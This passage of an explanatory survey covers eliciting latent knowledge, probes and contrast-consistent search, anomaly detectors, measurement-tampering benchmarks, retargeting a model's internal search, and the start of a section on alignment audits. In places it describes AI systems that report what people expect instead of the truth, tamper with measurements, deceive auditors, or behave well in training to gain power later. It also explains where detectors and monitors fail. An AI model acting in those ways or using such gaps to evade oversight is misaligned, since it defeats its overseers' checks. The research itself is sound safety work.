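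Without such a neuron, researchers who can see the network's internals have more evidence, but they still need a rule for deciding which interpretation of the network is correct. Christiano and colleagues expect the rule to combine consistency checks with a preference for interpretations that don't invent the concept from scratch. If researchers could define the rule fully, they could use it to train a reporter or to automate interpretability, and it would be a plausible solution to ELK.

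In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect that a diamond in the room after ten minutes will probably still be there after eleven. A direct translator's answers fit this expectation because the predictor's own computation links the two facts, perhaps through a large weight between two neurons. A human simulator's answers fit it because the simulator constructs a story that would make sense to a person. If researchers could trace these reasons, they could prefer reporters whose consistency comes from the predictor. Christiano and colleagues admitted that they had no good definition of a reason.

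For practical use, they suggested training many reporters with different data and penalties, and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. At least one reporter then has to report each problem, but it can be a different one each time. They warned that this stops working if the training rewards any of the reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with the others.

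## Experiments in reading what a model knows: probes and anomaly detectors

Most experiments on eliciting latent knowledge use language models and yes-or-no questions. The researchers know all the answers, but they train the reporter on only some of them and test it on the rest. The reporter is usually a probe, which is about the simplest kind there is. A probe that works shows that the concept was recoverable, at least for the questions tested.

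### How to train a probe

Researchers take a few thousand questions with known answers and run each one through the model. At a chosen layer and word position, they record the model's activations, a long list of numbers h. They then look for weights w and a constant b such that

p = σ(w·h + b)

is close to 1 when the right answer is yes and close to 0 when it is no. (The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.) This procedure is logistic regression, and it leaves the model itself unchanged. A cruder method, difference in means, sets w to the average activation for "yes" questions minus the average for "no" questions.

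The usual score for a probe is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

### Looking for truth without labels

People can't label the cases they most need a reporter for. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method meant to work without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

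CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the activations for both texts. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises

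(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe that always answers 0.5 would satisfy this term, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards 0. For example, the pair (0.9, 0.1) has a loss of 0.01, while (0.5, 0.5) has a loss of 0.25 and (0.9, 0.9) a loss of 1.45.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7 per cent. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt. These had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent, which suggests that the right answers were still in the activations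 when the model gave wrong ones.

But the loss is symmetric, so the pair (0.1, 0.9) also has a loss of 0.01. CCS therefore can't distinguish truth from falsehood, just as de Blanc's map couldn't distinguish C from 1 − C without a lamp. Burns and colleagues scored both readings and kept the more accurate one.

That takes only one bit of outside information, but we can also swap p⁺ and p⁻ for any single question, which reverses the answer to that question and leaves the total loss the same. With 1,000 questions, all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers therefore have the same loss. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that, for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, some probe reports that feature and has the lowest possible loss. These are the made-up interpretations described in the previous section.

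A linear probe can't compute most of those features, so the theorem doesn't settle what CCS finds in practice. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of film reviews and applied CCS to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy at detecting whether a review was positive fell to chance, 50 per cent. Many of the probes instead identified the added word without error.

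In another test, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion about the review, attributed to a character called Alice. CCS then mostly reported Alice's opinion. This result matters more for ELK, because a person's opinions also satisfy the rule about negation. If Alice thinks a review is positive, she doesn't think it is negative. The rule can't exclude a probe that reports what some person believes, so it can't exclude the human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to have the same problem.

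The rule also probably contributes little to CCS's performance. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis by Scott Emmons, which found that a standard statistical method is 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS on the same pairs. This method takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, and that CCS then relies on the next most prominent one being knowledge.

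### Models that make mistakes for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on each of twelve sets of questions. The resulting 96 "quirky" models were trained to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make a particular mistake, designed by the researchers, when the name is Bob.

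Bob accepts a sum if the first digit of the result is one too high, so he thinks 23 + 45 = 78. He also thinks a city is in the Northern hemisphere if and only if it is in the Eastern one, so he is right about Tokyo but wrong about New York and Sydney.

Each set of questions has a measure of difficulty, such as the size of the smaller number in a sum or how small a city is. Mallen and colleagues call the easiest quarter of the questions easy and the hardest quarter hard. In their main test, they trained probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with Bob in the prompt. When Alice answers, "what is true" and "what the model will say" both fit the labels. The two differ when Bob answers, so the test shows which one the probe learned.

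The table gives the average AUROC on hard questions, always measured against the truth.

| What the probe learned from | Where the test took place | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's answers, in Bob's prompts | Bob's prompts | 0.53 |
| Right answers to easy questions, in Alice's prompts | Bob's prompts | 0.79 |
| Right answers, in Bob's prompts | Bob's prompts | 0.86 |
| Right answers, in Alice's prompts | Alice's prompts | 0.87 |

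Mallen and colleagues take the first row as the floor and the last as the ceiling. The share of the lost performance that a probe recovers is then

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For the second row this is 75 per cent (76 using the rounded figures). That result came from the best method, logistic regression on pairs of texts like those in CCS, which recovered 89 per cent when the questions weren't restricted by difficulty.

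The third row shows that the information is present. Someone who has the right answers for Bob's prompts can use a linear probe to read the truth there almost as well as in Alice's. The gap between the second and third rows shows how much performance is lost by having only easy labels from a trustworthy speaker, though the probes in the third row also used a different layer. This gap is the difference between shared information and recoverability, and here it is fairly small.

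It is small partly because of the choice of layer. In the middle layers, the probes' outputs mostly still matched the truth when Bob was answering. In the later layers, some matched what Bob would say instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where the probe had at least 95 per cent of the best layer's advantage over guessing, measured on questions like those it was trained on. This rule requires no labels for Bob.

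Results also varied widely across question sets. The best method recovered 92 per cent for hemispheres but only 40 per cent for a set of science questions. For two of the sets, capitals and authors, the floor and the ceiling are so close that the percentage is meaningless. When Mallen and colleagues mixed many phrasings of the questions for one model, the average over all methods fell from 63 to 41 per cent.

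CCS recovered 54 per cent when trained on Alice's easy questions but 15 per cent when trained on all the questions, even though it was meant to learn from questions that nobody can label. However, it rarely switched to reporting Bob's answers, and its accuracy on familiar questions predicted its accuracy on new ones. Mallen and colleagues suggest looking for a method that uses labels and has these advantages.

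### What the transfer shows about a shared variable

The transfer from Alice to Bob is good evidence that part of the model's state tracks the right answer. If the probe's interpretation were only an artifact of fitting its labels, the probe would be unlikely to get harder questions right in prompts where the model itself gets them wrong.

There is much weaker evidence that people can set that part separately or that later computation uses it, as a shared variable requires. Mallen and colleagues tried writing as well as reading, by reflecting the activations along the probe's direction:

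h′ = h − 2((h − μ)·w) w

Here μ is the average activation and w has length 1. The reflection reverses the part of the state that the probe reads and leaves everything orthogonal to it unchanged. The directions from difference in means changed the model's answers much more than those from logistic regression, so a direction that is good for reading the model's state is not necessarily good for changing its answers. In the middle layers, where reading transferred best, the reflections had relatively little effect. The model may not use those directions much. Another explanation, from Mallen and colleagues, is that the edit puts the model in an unfamiliar state and the errors build up over the remaining layers. They left the effect of changing Alice's representations on Bob's answers to future work.

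The probe also tracks something narrower than truth in general. The city probe learned from questions about one hemisphere, and every "yes" was a northern city, so its direction could just mean "northern". Such narrow probes would be enough for ELK, but people would need labels for every concept they care about. However, Burns and colleagues found that CCS transfers between unrelated tasks, which suggests that some of the models have a more general direction for truth.

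Quirky models are also an easy case for ELK. Fine-tuning taught them the right answers to hard questions as well as easy ones, but people can't teach a model answers they don't know. Bob's name also shows when the model will err. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model might instead always use a method that doesn't track the truth but happens to give the right answer wherever people can check. A probe would then have no context like Alice's, where the model's answers do track the truth, to learn from. They also acknowledge that it's hard to believe a model keeps a separate record of every possible speaker's opinions in every context.

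Later experiments put different kinds of hidden knowledge into models. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared neither in the prompts nor openly in the training data. They recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its activations. One of their tools, the logit lens, turns the model's intermediate states into words by applying its own output layer to them. It works without a new translator because the secret is already in the model's vocabulary, which may not be true of a diamond's location.

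*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows, whereas other recent work trains a separate decoder to describe activations (discussed in the section on interpretability audits). The persona has direct access to the model's internal states. But people have to train it on cases they can judge, so it could still learn to be a human simulator rather than a direct translator.

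### Raising an alarm without translating

An anomaly detector may need less than a probe does. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the ELK problem, proposes to detect when a model predicts a good-looking outcome for an unusual reason. In the vault example, people collect cases where they are sure nobody tampered with anything and where the camera shows a diamond because it is there. If the camera later shows a diamond for some other reason, the detector raises an alarm. People don't have to find the diamond in the model's state or know what the other reason is.

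In system B, if N was 0 in all the trusted cases, the probe "read M" is right in those cases but wrong whenever N is 1. A detector that compares new states with the trusted ones will flag N = 1 as a new value in the second slot, even if nobody has worked out that C = M xor N. But it raises the same alarm for both states with N = 1, and in one of them C is 1 and the diamond is safe.

Mallen and colleagues built such a detector for their quirky models. For each of Alice's easy questions, they collected the outputs of probes at every layer into one list x. They calculated the average list μ and the matrix Σ, which describes how the entries vary together. The score of a new case is its Mahalanobis distance from the trusted ones:

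√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

This is like ordinary distance, but it gives more weight to deviations in directions where the trusted cases vary little. With the best probes, the detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95, even though it had been given no examples of Bob.

That figure depended on the names. All the trusted prompts contained "Alice" and none of the anomalous ones did, so a detector could succeed by detecting the changed name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, repeated the experiment with 16 names for speakers who answer correctly and 16 for speakers who make Bob's mistakes. The test used only names that were new to the detector. Detection got worse or no better on nearly every set of questions.

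The same kind of distance, computed from the model's activations, had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. The best detectors were perfect or nearly perfect on arithmetic. All the detectors together averaged close to 0.5 on both models for judging whether a review was positive, and 0.91 on Mistral and 0.49 on Llama for the populations of cities. Llama had not learned some of Bob's mistakes, so there was little to detect on those questions, but it had learned the ones about reviews and populations. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked for all models and tasks.

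They also trained a truth probe on common misconceptions and correct statements. Its average AUROC for telling the two kinds of speaker apart was only 0.64 on Mistral. The test measured how well the probe detected Bob's way of answering, not how well it judged each answer, but it does show that a general direction for falsehood was not much use as an anomaly detector.

The detectors did about as well when Bob's answer was right as when it was wrong. For the distance on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.83 where the two speakers agree and 0.79 where they disagree. The method should behave this way, since Bob's rule differs from the other speaker's even when their answers match. It also means that an alarm is no evidence that that particular answer is false.

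Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous cases follow bell curves of the same width, and the alarm threshold is set so that 1 per cent of normal cases trigger a false alarm. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 then catches half of the anomalies, and one with 0.82 catches about 15 per cent. If one output in 1,000 is anomalous, 100,000 outputs contain 100 anomalies. The better detector catches 50 of them but also raises 999 false alarms, so about one alarm in 21 is real. For the weaker detector, about one alarm in 70 is real. Somebody has to investigate every alarm without knowing from it what to look for.

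### Tampering with the measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes a test that is closer to the vault. It uses short Python programs in which a list represents a vault that initially contains a diamond object. A protector and a robber then each carry out several actions. Three measurements check whether something in the vault shines like a diamond, whether something in it is as hard as a diamond, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault. In some programs, the robber takes the diamond but other actions make all three checks pass, for example by replacing the function that prints the vault.

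The researchers trained a small model to predict the measurements and then tried to separate real successes from fake ones. As in ELK, they had true labels only for simple programs without tampering. They also made three other datasets. One is about an AI that has to earn a profit and may deceive its auditors, another is about editing texts according to a list of rules, and the third is about code that passes its tests but may still be wrong.

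One technique uses cases where the measurements disagree. If two sensors show a diamond and the third doesn't, an attempt at tampering has probably failed. A probe can learn to tell these cases from the trusted ones, and may then also recognise cases where the tampering succeeded. On the stories about profit, this worked better than the other methods but far worse than a probe trained on true labels, which was nearly perfect. Probes trained only on the trusted stories did worse than chance, tending to rate fake successes above real ones. On the code, the new techniques did worse than simple baselines and fell far short of the probe trained on true labels.

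Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, but the paper is inconsistent about how well they did. According to the text, none of them came close to the probe with true labels, but a summary table lists all four as coming close. The researchers also wrote the tampering into the data themselves instead of training an AI that tampers, and they consider the diamond dataset their least realistic.

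### The obstacles at ARC

ARC wants a detector that works in the worst case. David Matolcsi, who worked on this at ARC until January 2025, explained in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) why he had become sceptical. He worried most that nobody knew what the algorithm would look like.

Matolcsi also doubts that an anomaly detector can tell harmless novelty from tampering. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in the trusted cases, and the AI defends the diamond with its own nanobots. The diamond stays in the vault, but not for the usual reason. Matolcsi's colleagues agreed that something this strange would set off a false alarm. He suspected that a robber with a new type of drill would be enough, while others expected false alarms only in more outlandish cases. A reply from ARC in the companion post *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* lists false positives among the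 biggest objections.

ARC's answer to this problem resembles the technique of Roger and colleagues. People could use the predictor to see what would happen if the AI took only some of its planned actions, and treat contradictory sensors as a sign of tampering. Tampering that stops halfway leaves the sensors in disagreement, whereas an honest defence that stops halfway may lose the diamond but won't make the cameras contradict each other. Matolcsi likes the idea but gives a case where it fails. If the robber attacks the cameras and the AI defends them, half a defence leaves some cameras accurate and others not, so the detector wrongly flags an honest AI.

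ARC also studied an easier problem, in which the meaning of an anomaly is clear. A trusted slow model and an untrusted fast one solve the same tasks, and an anomaly is any case where the fast model departs from what the slow one would do. The hard part is detecting this without running the slow model. As Matolcsi understood the plan, ARC would look for parts of the fast model that play the same role as parts of the slow one. His counterexample is a slow chess model that searches every possible continuation and a fast neural network that often picks the same move. He can't imagine matching the network's activations to parts of that search. If he is right, this version of the method needs the correspondence between variables that anomaly detection was supposed to make unnecessary.

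He also objects that an AI might behave well in training only because doing so will help it gain power later. If it then turned against people, it would be acting for the same reason as before. A detector that defined "the usual reason" broadly would miss this, and one that defined it narrowly would keep raising false alarms.

ARC has since changed its approach. A 2026 reply to the companion post acknowledges that the earlier plans were unclear about which facts need an explanation. ARC now aims to explain everything a network computes, with an explanation about as large as the network, and to treat only facts about the outside data as given. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director hopes that such explanations would make it possible to predict when a model will stop being accurate, for instance because it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. He puts the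 chance that finding explanations is about as easy as training the networks below 50 per cent, and the chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at roughly 10 per cent.

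## Retargeting the search: replacing the goal inside a trained system

Probes and anomaly detectors only read a model's state. With good enough access to that state, people might also change the system's goal. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth argues that if people had great interpretability tools, they could skip most of the complicated alignment schemes and put the right goal into the system directly. He calls this strategy "Just Retarget the Search".

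### The proposal

The search is a process inside the system that looks for plans to achieve some target. A route planner contains a simple one that can look for a path between any two places on a map, so you can change the destination from Seattle to San Francisco without changing the program. Wentworth calls a search that accepts many different targets general-purpose, or retargetable. Such a search can also call itself on smaller problems. When planning a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, it can first look for a route to Sacramento. Wentworth expects trained systems to develop this kind of search partly because such recursion is useful.

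The proposal assumes some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, so that the AI ends up with its own concept of a goal that people would want it to have. Wentworth's candidates for this goal are human values, what the user intends, imitation of a human, and corrigibility, which is roughly a willingness to accept correction. The proposal also assumes that training produces a general-purpose search. This second assumption comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which argued that a trained network may become a mesa-optimiser, meaning an optimiser with its own objective.

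If both assumptions hold, people would take three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept of the intended goal.
2. Find the search process and the input that holds its target.
3. Make the concept the search's target, by setting that input or rewiring it.

Wentworth expects the first step to be more like writing a description in the AI's own concepts than picking a concept from a list. *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2023) argues that specifying a target takes less data when the AI's representations are closer to human abstractions. Wentworth guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express than "human values". He also thinks people will probably have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it is only partly formed, because the system may become misaligned if they wait.

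Alignment researchers often distinguish choosing a good goal (outer alignment) from getting the trained system to pursue it (inner alignment). Wentworth claims that retargeting eliminates the inner problem, because people set the system's objective directly. It leaves the outer problem unsolved, and he doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He recommends it as a baseline for thinking about the problems that remain.

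### Two places that need a shared variable

A small model shows what the three steps require. Suppose the AI's world model predicts a state z(a) for each plan a, and the search picks the plan with the highest score

w · z(a) = w₁z₁(a) + w₂z₂(a) + …

The weights w are the goal slot. In system A, which stores C and N, people can set w = (1, 0) to make the search pursue C. In system B, which stores M (C xor N) instead of C, the same edit makes the search pursue M, and no other weights make it pursue C. Even if people know how to decode C from M and N, they can't write that decoder into the slot, because it only accepts weights on M and N.

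The goal slot also has to be a shared variable. Editing a copy of the target that the search doesn't use would change nothing, even if a probe reads that copy without error. The search may also use several copies, one for comparing finished plans and another for deciding which plans to explore. If people overwrite only the first, the system will develop plans for the old goal and judge them by the new one. Or the activations may encode the target together with something else, such as the time left for planning, so that an edit changes both.

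Even if a system has a clean goal slot and a clean concept, the concept must be the kind of thing the slot can hold. For example, a route planner may have a good variable for how scenic each road is, but its goal slot holds a location, so nobody can write "drive on scenic roads" there.

A two-way translator could help write to the goal slot, as it did for C in system B. It helps less with the concept, because the search has to evaluate its target for every outcome it considers, and the translator would have to run each time.

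The task is easier if programmers built the search themselves. A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* points out that the proposal also works for model-based reinforcement learning, the kind of system in Byrnes's plan. The designers of such a system know where the value function is, so they only have to find the concept.

### Scoring the candidates from outside

If the goal is recoverable but the AI has no variable for it, people could use a learned decoder, as in value pointing, to do the final ranking of candidate plans outside the network. They would not have to write to the goal slot, but they would still have to find the search and know which activations represent a candidate plan's outcome rather than the present situation.

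The decoder has to be right about imagined outcomes, most of which will never happen and which nobody can label, and the search selects for its errors. There is a useful guarantee if the error is small everywhere. Wentworth's *The Plan* (2023) gives the result without the proof, which is short. Write V(a) for the true value of plan a and D(a) for its decoded value, and suppose they never differ by more than ε. If a′ is the plan with the highest decoded value and a\* is the truly best plan, then

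V(a′) ≥ D(a′) − ε ≥ D(a\*) − ε ≥ V(a\*) − 2ε

The middle step holds because the decoder rates the chosen plan, a′, at least as high as the best plan, a\*. So a′ is at most 2ε worse than a\*, however many plans the search considers. Wentworth concludes that approximation is harmless and that the danger lies in regions where the approximation breaks down completely. But a test on labelled cases can't establish an error bound for every plan the search can reach.

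The fallback also chooses only among plans selected for the old goal. Suppose the system generates 1,000 plans whose values under the old and new goals are independent standard normal variables. It keeps the ten best plans for the old goal, and a perfect decoder then picks the best of these for the new goal. The chosen plan's value under the new goal averages 1.54, compared with 3.24 if the decoder had scored all 1,000. If the two goals conflict, with a correlation of −0.5, the average is roughly zero, no better than a random plan.

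People could step in before the system discards any plans, but they would have to find every place where it discards them and run the decoder far more often. Many plans at those stages are incomplete and have no predicted outcome to decode. The decoder would have to estimate how promising each one is, which is much of the work of planning.

People would also have to refit the decoder whenever the AI's variables changed. If the goal were one of the AI's own concepts, the AI would keep updating that concept, though not necessarily as people would want.

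### Whether trained systems contain such a search

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, raised two objections in an exchange under Wentworth's post. He agreed that retargeting was an interesting baseline, but he preferred some of the "complicated schemes". First, they don't depend on the system having a retargetable search, and he thought the systems that matter probably wouldn't have one. Second, they gain something even from weak interpretability tools. In debate, for example, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Even if the debaters can only show which neurons are active, one can point out that the other seems to be thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting can't use evidence like this. Wentworth accepted that these were the relevant points of disagreement.

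Evan Murphy asked why Shah doubted that such searches would develop. Shah answered that the assumption is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and that we know little about how it works. Search also takes a lot of computation. A model that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work is in generating them, and retargeting the final comparison may not help much. The example with ten surviving plans shows how large this effect can be.

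Wentworth replied that search doesn't have to mean trying everything. A\*, a standard path-finding algorithm, adds the length of the path to a point and an estimate of the distance left to the goal, and explores the points with the lowest totals first. Shah thought A\* supported his own argument, because anyone retargeting it would have to replace the estimate as well as the goal.

Suppose a search starts at cell 10 of a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 20, and its target is changed from cell 20 to cell 0. The old estimate of the remaining distance, 20 − n steps from cell n, is left in place. The search examines cells in order of steps taken plus estimated steps remaining. This total is 10 for every cell to the right of the start, but 12 for cell 9 (one step taken and an estimated eleven remaining). The search therefore examines all ten cells on the right before it tries the left, and does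 twice the necessary work. The waste can be far greater in problems where each step opens several new branches.

According to Wentworth, a general-purpose search can generate its own estimates by relaxing the problem, or ignoring some of its constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to any target. In the corridor, the estimate would become the distance to cell 0 as soon as the target changed. He also expects many useful heuristics to depend on the environment rather than the goal.

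Shah then distinguished two designs. In one, the whole system is a single search with one fixed goal. He saw no reason why training wouldn't fill such a system with heuristics specific to that goal. In the other, a larger system formulates problems and hands them to a search subroutine. He asked what retargeting would mean there, since another part of the system decides what the subroutine works on. Wentworth had roughly the second design in mind. He would replace only the target of the *outermost* search call, so the system could still set itself subproblems. Shah found this architecture plausible and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. But he still expected real systems to be more tuned to their training domains, with search in a minor role.

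Another commenter used the chess program Stockfish to make a similar point about competition. Stockfish combines a search with heuristics for judging who will win. If someone retargeted it to maximise the number of pawns it ever has, those heuristics and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. The commenter expected specialised heuristics to multiply a system's speed, so a retargeted AI might lose badly to AIs that still had their original goals. Wentworth answered that most of the extreme risk comes from general rather than specialised systems. But as the commenter noted, even general systems are much better at some tasks than others. A retargeted AI might pursue human values competently and still be far less effective than a rival, though how much that matters depends on how strong the competition is.

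One participant suggested using interpretability to detect a search and read its target, then restarting training with different settings if the target is wrong. This only requires the target to be recoverable. But repeating this until the target looks right also selects for systems whose wrong target is misread as the right one.

It also isn't clear what to look for. *Searching for Search* (2022) starts from the usual picture of a system that searches according to an explicitly represented objective. It concludes that "we don't even know what 'search' is" and that the space of search algorithms is probably much larger than the familiar examples suggest.

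### Whether anyone could retarget a person

Shah asked whether people could retarget an adult human if they could understand and edit the brain, and he expected that they could not. Wentworth thought it was basically possible, though the result would be quite unlike a normal human. He cited a colleague whose tasks at work had included building a prototype office, calming neighbours during a party and finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice. He argued that someone who can do all this must have a retargetable search, but thought most people spend little of their time using it.

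The argument resumed in the comments on Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025). One commenter accepted that, after perhaps another century of philosophy and neuroscience, someone might be able to edit a person to work on a given mathematical problem for ten minutes, but thought that over longer periods the person's habits, principles and other drives would take over again. So a person has a slot for the current task, but this doesn't show that they have one for an ultimate goal.

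Another commenter replied that we can plan as if we had completely different goals, and that these plans aren't much worse than our usual ones. If an edit could start this kind of planning and keep it from ever stopping, it would redirect a lot of planning ability. The commenter thought that current alignment techniques work somewhat like this, as a role-play that doesn't end.

The sceptic then imagined a clever person who spends fifty years alone on an island and has to work on one problem in number theory. To solve it, they must be able to ask which questions are worth studying, and it is hard to keep that ability while preventing them from asking "why am I working on this?" After several hours of thought, the sceptic became somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, provided that losing about 90 per cent of the person's effort was acceptable.

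Language models already accept new tasks through their prompts, so a prompt is a kind of slot for short-term goals that people can use without finding anything inside the model. But a durable goal would have to survive the model's own reflection and learning, and the ease of prompting doesn't show that any single part of the model holds such a goal.

### What the later plans keep

The proposal is still part of Wentworth's plan. In both *The Plan* (2023) and its 2025 successor, researchers first understand abstraction well enough for interpretability to work robustly, then look through the AI's concepts for a good target and retarget the search. Wentworth calls this a median plan among many. He mostly researches abstraction because he thinks other plans get stuck there too.

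The 2023 plan uses ROME, a technique for editing facts in a language model, to illustrate what is missing. ROME makes a small change to the network's weights to alter a fact, such as making the model treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome. One could imagine editing a goal in the same way. Wentworth says that such techniques don't work very robustly because the components people edit usually represent several unrelated things. He thinks this happens because researchers pick a unit that is easy to measure, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space, and assume that the network uses it as a unit too.

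He also reports a small experiment on finding a known structure in an unfamiliar system. He looked for a naive Bayes model, a very simple probabilistic model, inside equations that describe how the bacterium *E. coli* moves in response to chemicals. The problem was extremely unstable numerically because the match was badly underdetermined. Anyone looking for a search and its goal slot inside a network may face the same difficulty, and would have a much less precise description of what to look for.

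For retargeting, Wentworth wants a robust two-way translation between the network's concepts and ours. He hopes for a theorem showing that certain structures in a trained system tend to match natural abstractions in its environment. If general-purpose search also turns out to be common, he thinks this would remove the main obstacle to retargeting. If it doesn't, the theorem would still make interpretability much more powerful.

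### Moving the cheese inside a maze agent

Researchers have redirected at least one small trained agent by editing its activations. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network that moves through a maze towards a piece of cheese. The researchers identified 11 channels that seemed to track the cheese. (A channel is a grid of activations whose positions correspond roughly to places in the maze.) They edited these channels to steer the network towards other squares.

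They scored the effect by how strongly the edited network favoured the path from the start to the chosen square. The score averaged 0.647 over all legal squares in 13 × 13 mazes when they edited only channel 55, and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. It is a normalised path probability, so 0.695 doesn't mean that the agent reached the square in 69.5 per cent of runs.

Placing the real cheese on the chosen square worked better than any of the edits. The researchers concluded that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they didn't find. The network therefore stores the goal's location in more than one place. One channel gives most of the control, ten more add only about 0.05, and some of the remaining control lies outside these channels. The edits also became less effective as the mazes got larger.

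The experiment shows that people can, at least partially, edit a goal-related variable in a trained network. But the edited channels mark locations, so changing them can only redirect the agent to another square in the maze. It couldn't make the agent prefer short corridors or avoid cheese. It is also unclear whether the edit changes the agent's goal, as Wentworth's proposal requires, or its belief about where the cheese is. Both would have the same effect in this network, because the agent goes to whatever location the channels mark. A more capable system with the same edit might still have cheese as its goal and would notice on arrival that there was none.

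### Plans that people can read and rewrite

Sokoban is a better test of planning. The player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied Sokoban agents that use DRC, a recurrent network architecture that carries its internal state from one move to the next. The main agent, DRC(3,3), has three layers and does three rounds of computation per move. The agents learned by model-free reinforcement learning, so nobody gave them a planning algorithm.

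*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes probes trained to predict the agent's future actions and other features from its activations. One probe predicts, for every square, the direction a box will move from there. Changing the activations to alter this probe's output also changed the boxes' later movements. Of the probes tried, this one had the strongest effect on what the agent did. The paper calls the sequence of box movements a plan because it contains most of what is needed to solve a level, and considers the result strong evidence that the agent represents and uses plans.

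*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) decodes two concepts for each square, one about the agent's movements and one about the boxes'. The agent seems to use these concepts to refine its plan over successive rounds of computation. The researchers tested whether they could change the plan in levels that contain a shortcut for the agent or for a box, using untrained probes as a control. They repeated the analysis on two other agents, one with one layer and nine rounds of computation and one with nine layers and one round. The one-layer agent was clearly less capable, but it also appeared to represent both concepts, and edits to its own route were very successful. The finding is therefore not limited to one network, although all these agents share a basic architecture and play the same game.

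Later work on the DRC agent removed the need for probes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reads the plan directly from individual channels and explains much of how the network's convolutional kernels build it. Together with the earlier edits, this makes the planned moves some of the best examples of shared variables in a trained agent, because people can read them, change them and see later computation use the change.

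But editing the agent's plan doesn't change its goal. An edit that sends a box left instead of right gives the agent a different route to complete the same task. To make the agent pursue a different goal this way, people would have to work out the new plan themselves and write it in square by square. Retargeting is attractive because the AI would do that planning.

It is also uncertain how much these agents search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* suggests that the agent searches from both ends of the problem at once. The 2024 study, however, found "very limited evidence" of search. The agent sometimes dropped one plan for another, but the researchers didn't find several plans represented at once or any mechanism for comparing their values. Wentworth's third step needs a place to write the system's standard for judging plans, but a network can plan quite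 well without keeping that standard in any one place.

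## Interpretability audits: looking for hidden objectives and certifying their absence

People who can't find where a network stores its goal can't replace the goal, but they may still be able to tell that something is wrong with it. An alignment audit is a search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a trained model, usually before its developer releases it. Auditors need far more to report that a model has no problem than to report that it has one.

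To find a problem, auditors need only one recoverable trace of it, such as an odd sentence in an answer, a suspicious document in the training data, or an activation that makes no sense in context. They can follow it up with ordinary questions, even if they can't read the rest of the network.

Suppose auditors can read a set of variables V in the model's state, and all of them look harmless. The auditors can certify that there is no problem only if V mediates between the state and the behaviour, meaning that while V stays fixed, no change elsewhere in the state can make the model do harm. They also have to consider the variables together. For example, neither slot of the two-bit system B reveals C by itself, so if B misbehaves exactly when C is 1, an auditor who checks the slots one at a time will pass it.

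### The auditing game

Researchers can test an audit only on models whose problems they already know, so they plant the problems themselves. In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden problem into a model and other groups, who don't know what it is, try to find it. Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 and reported it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

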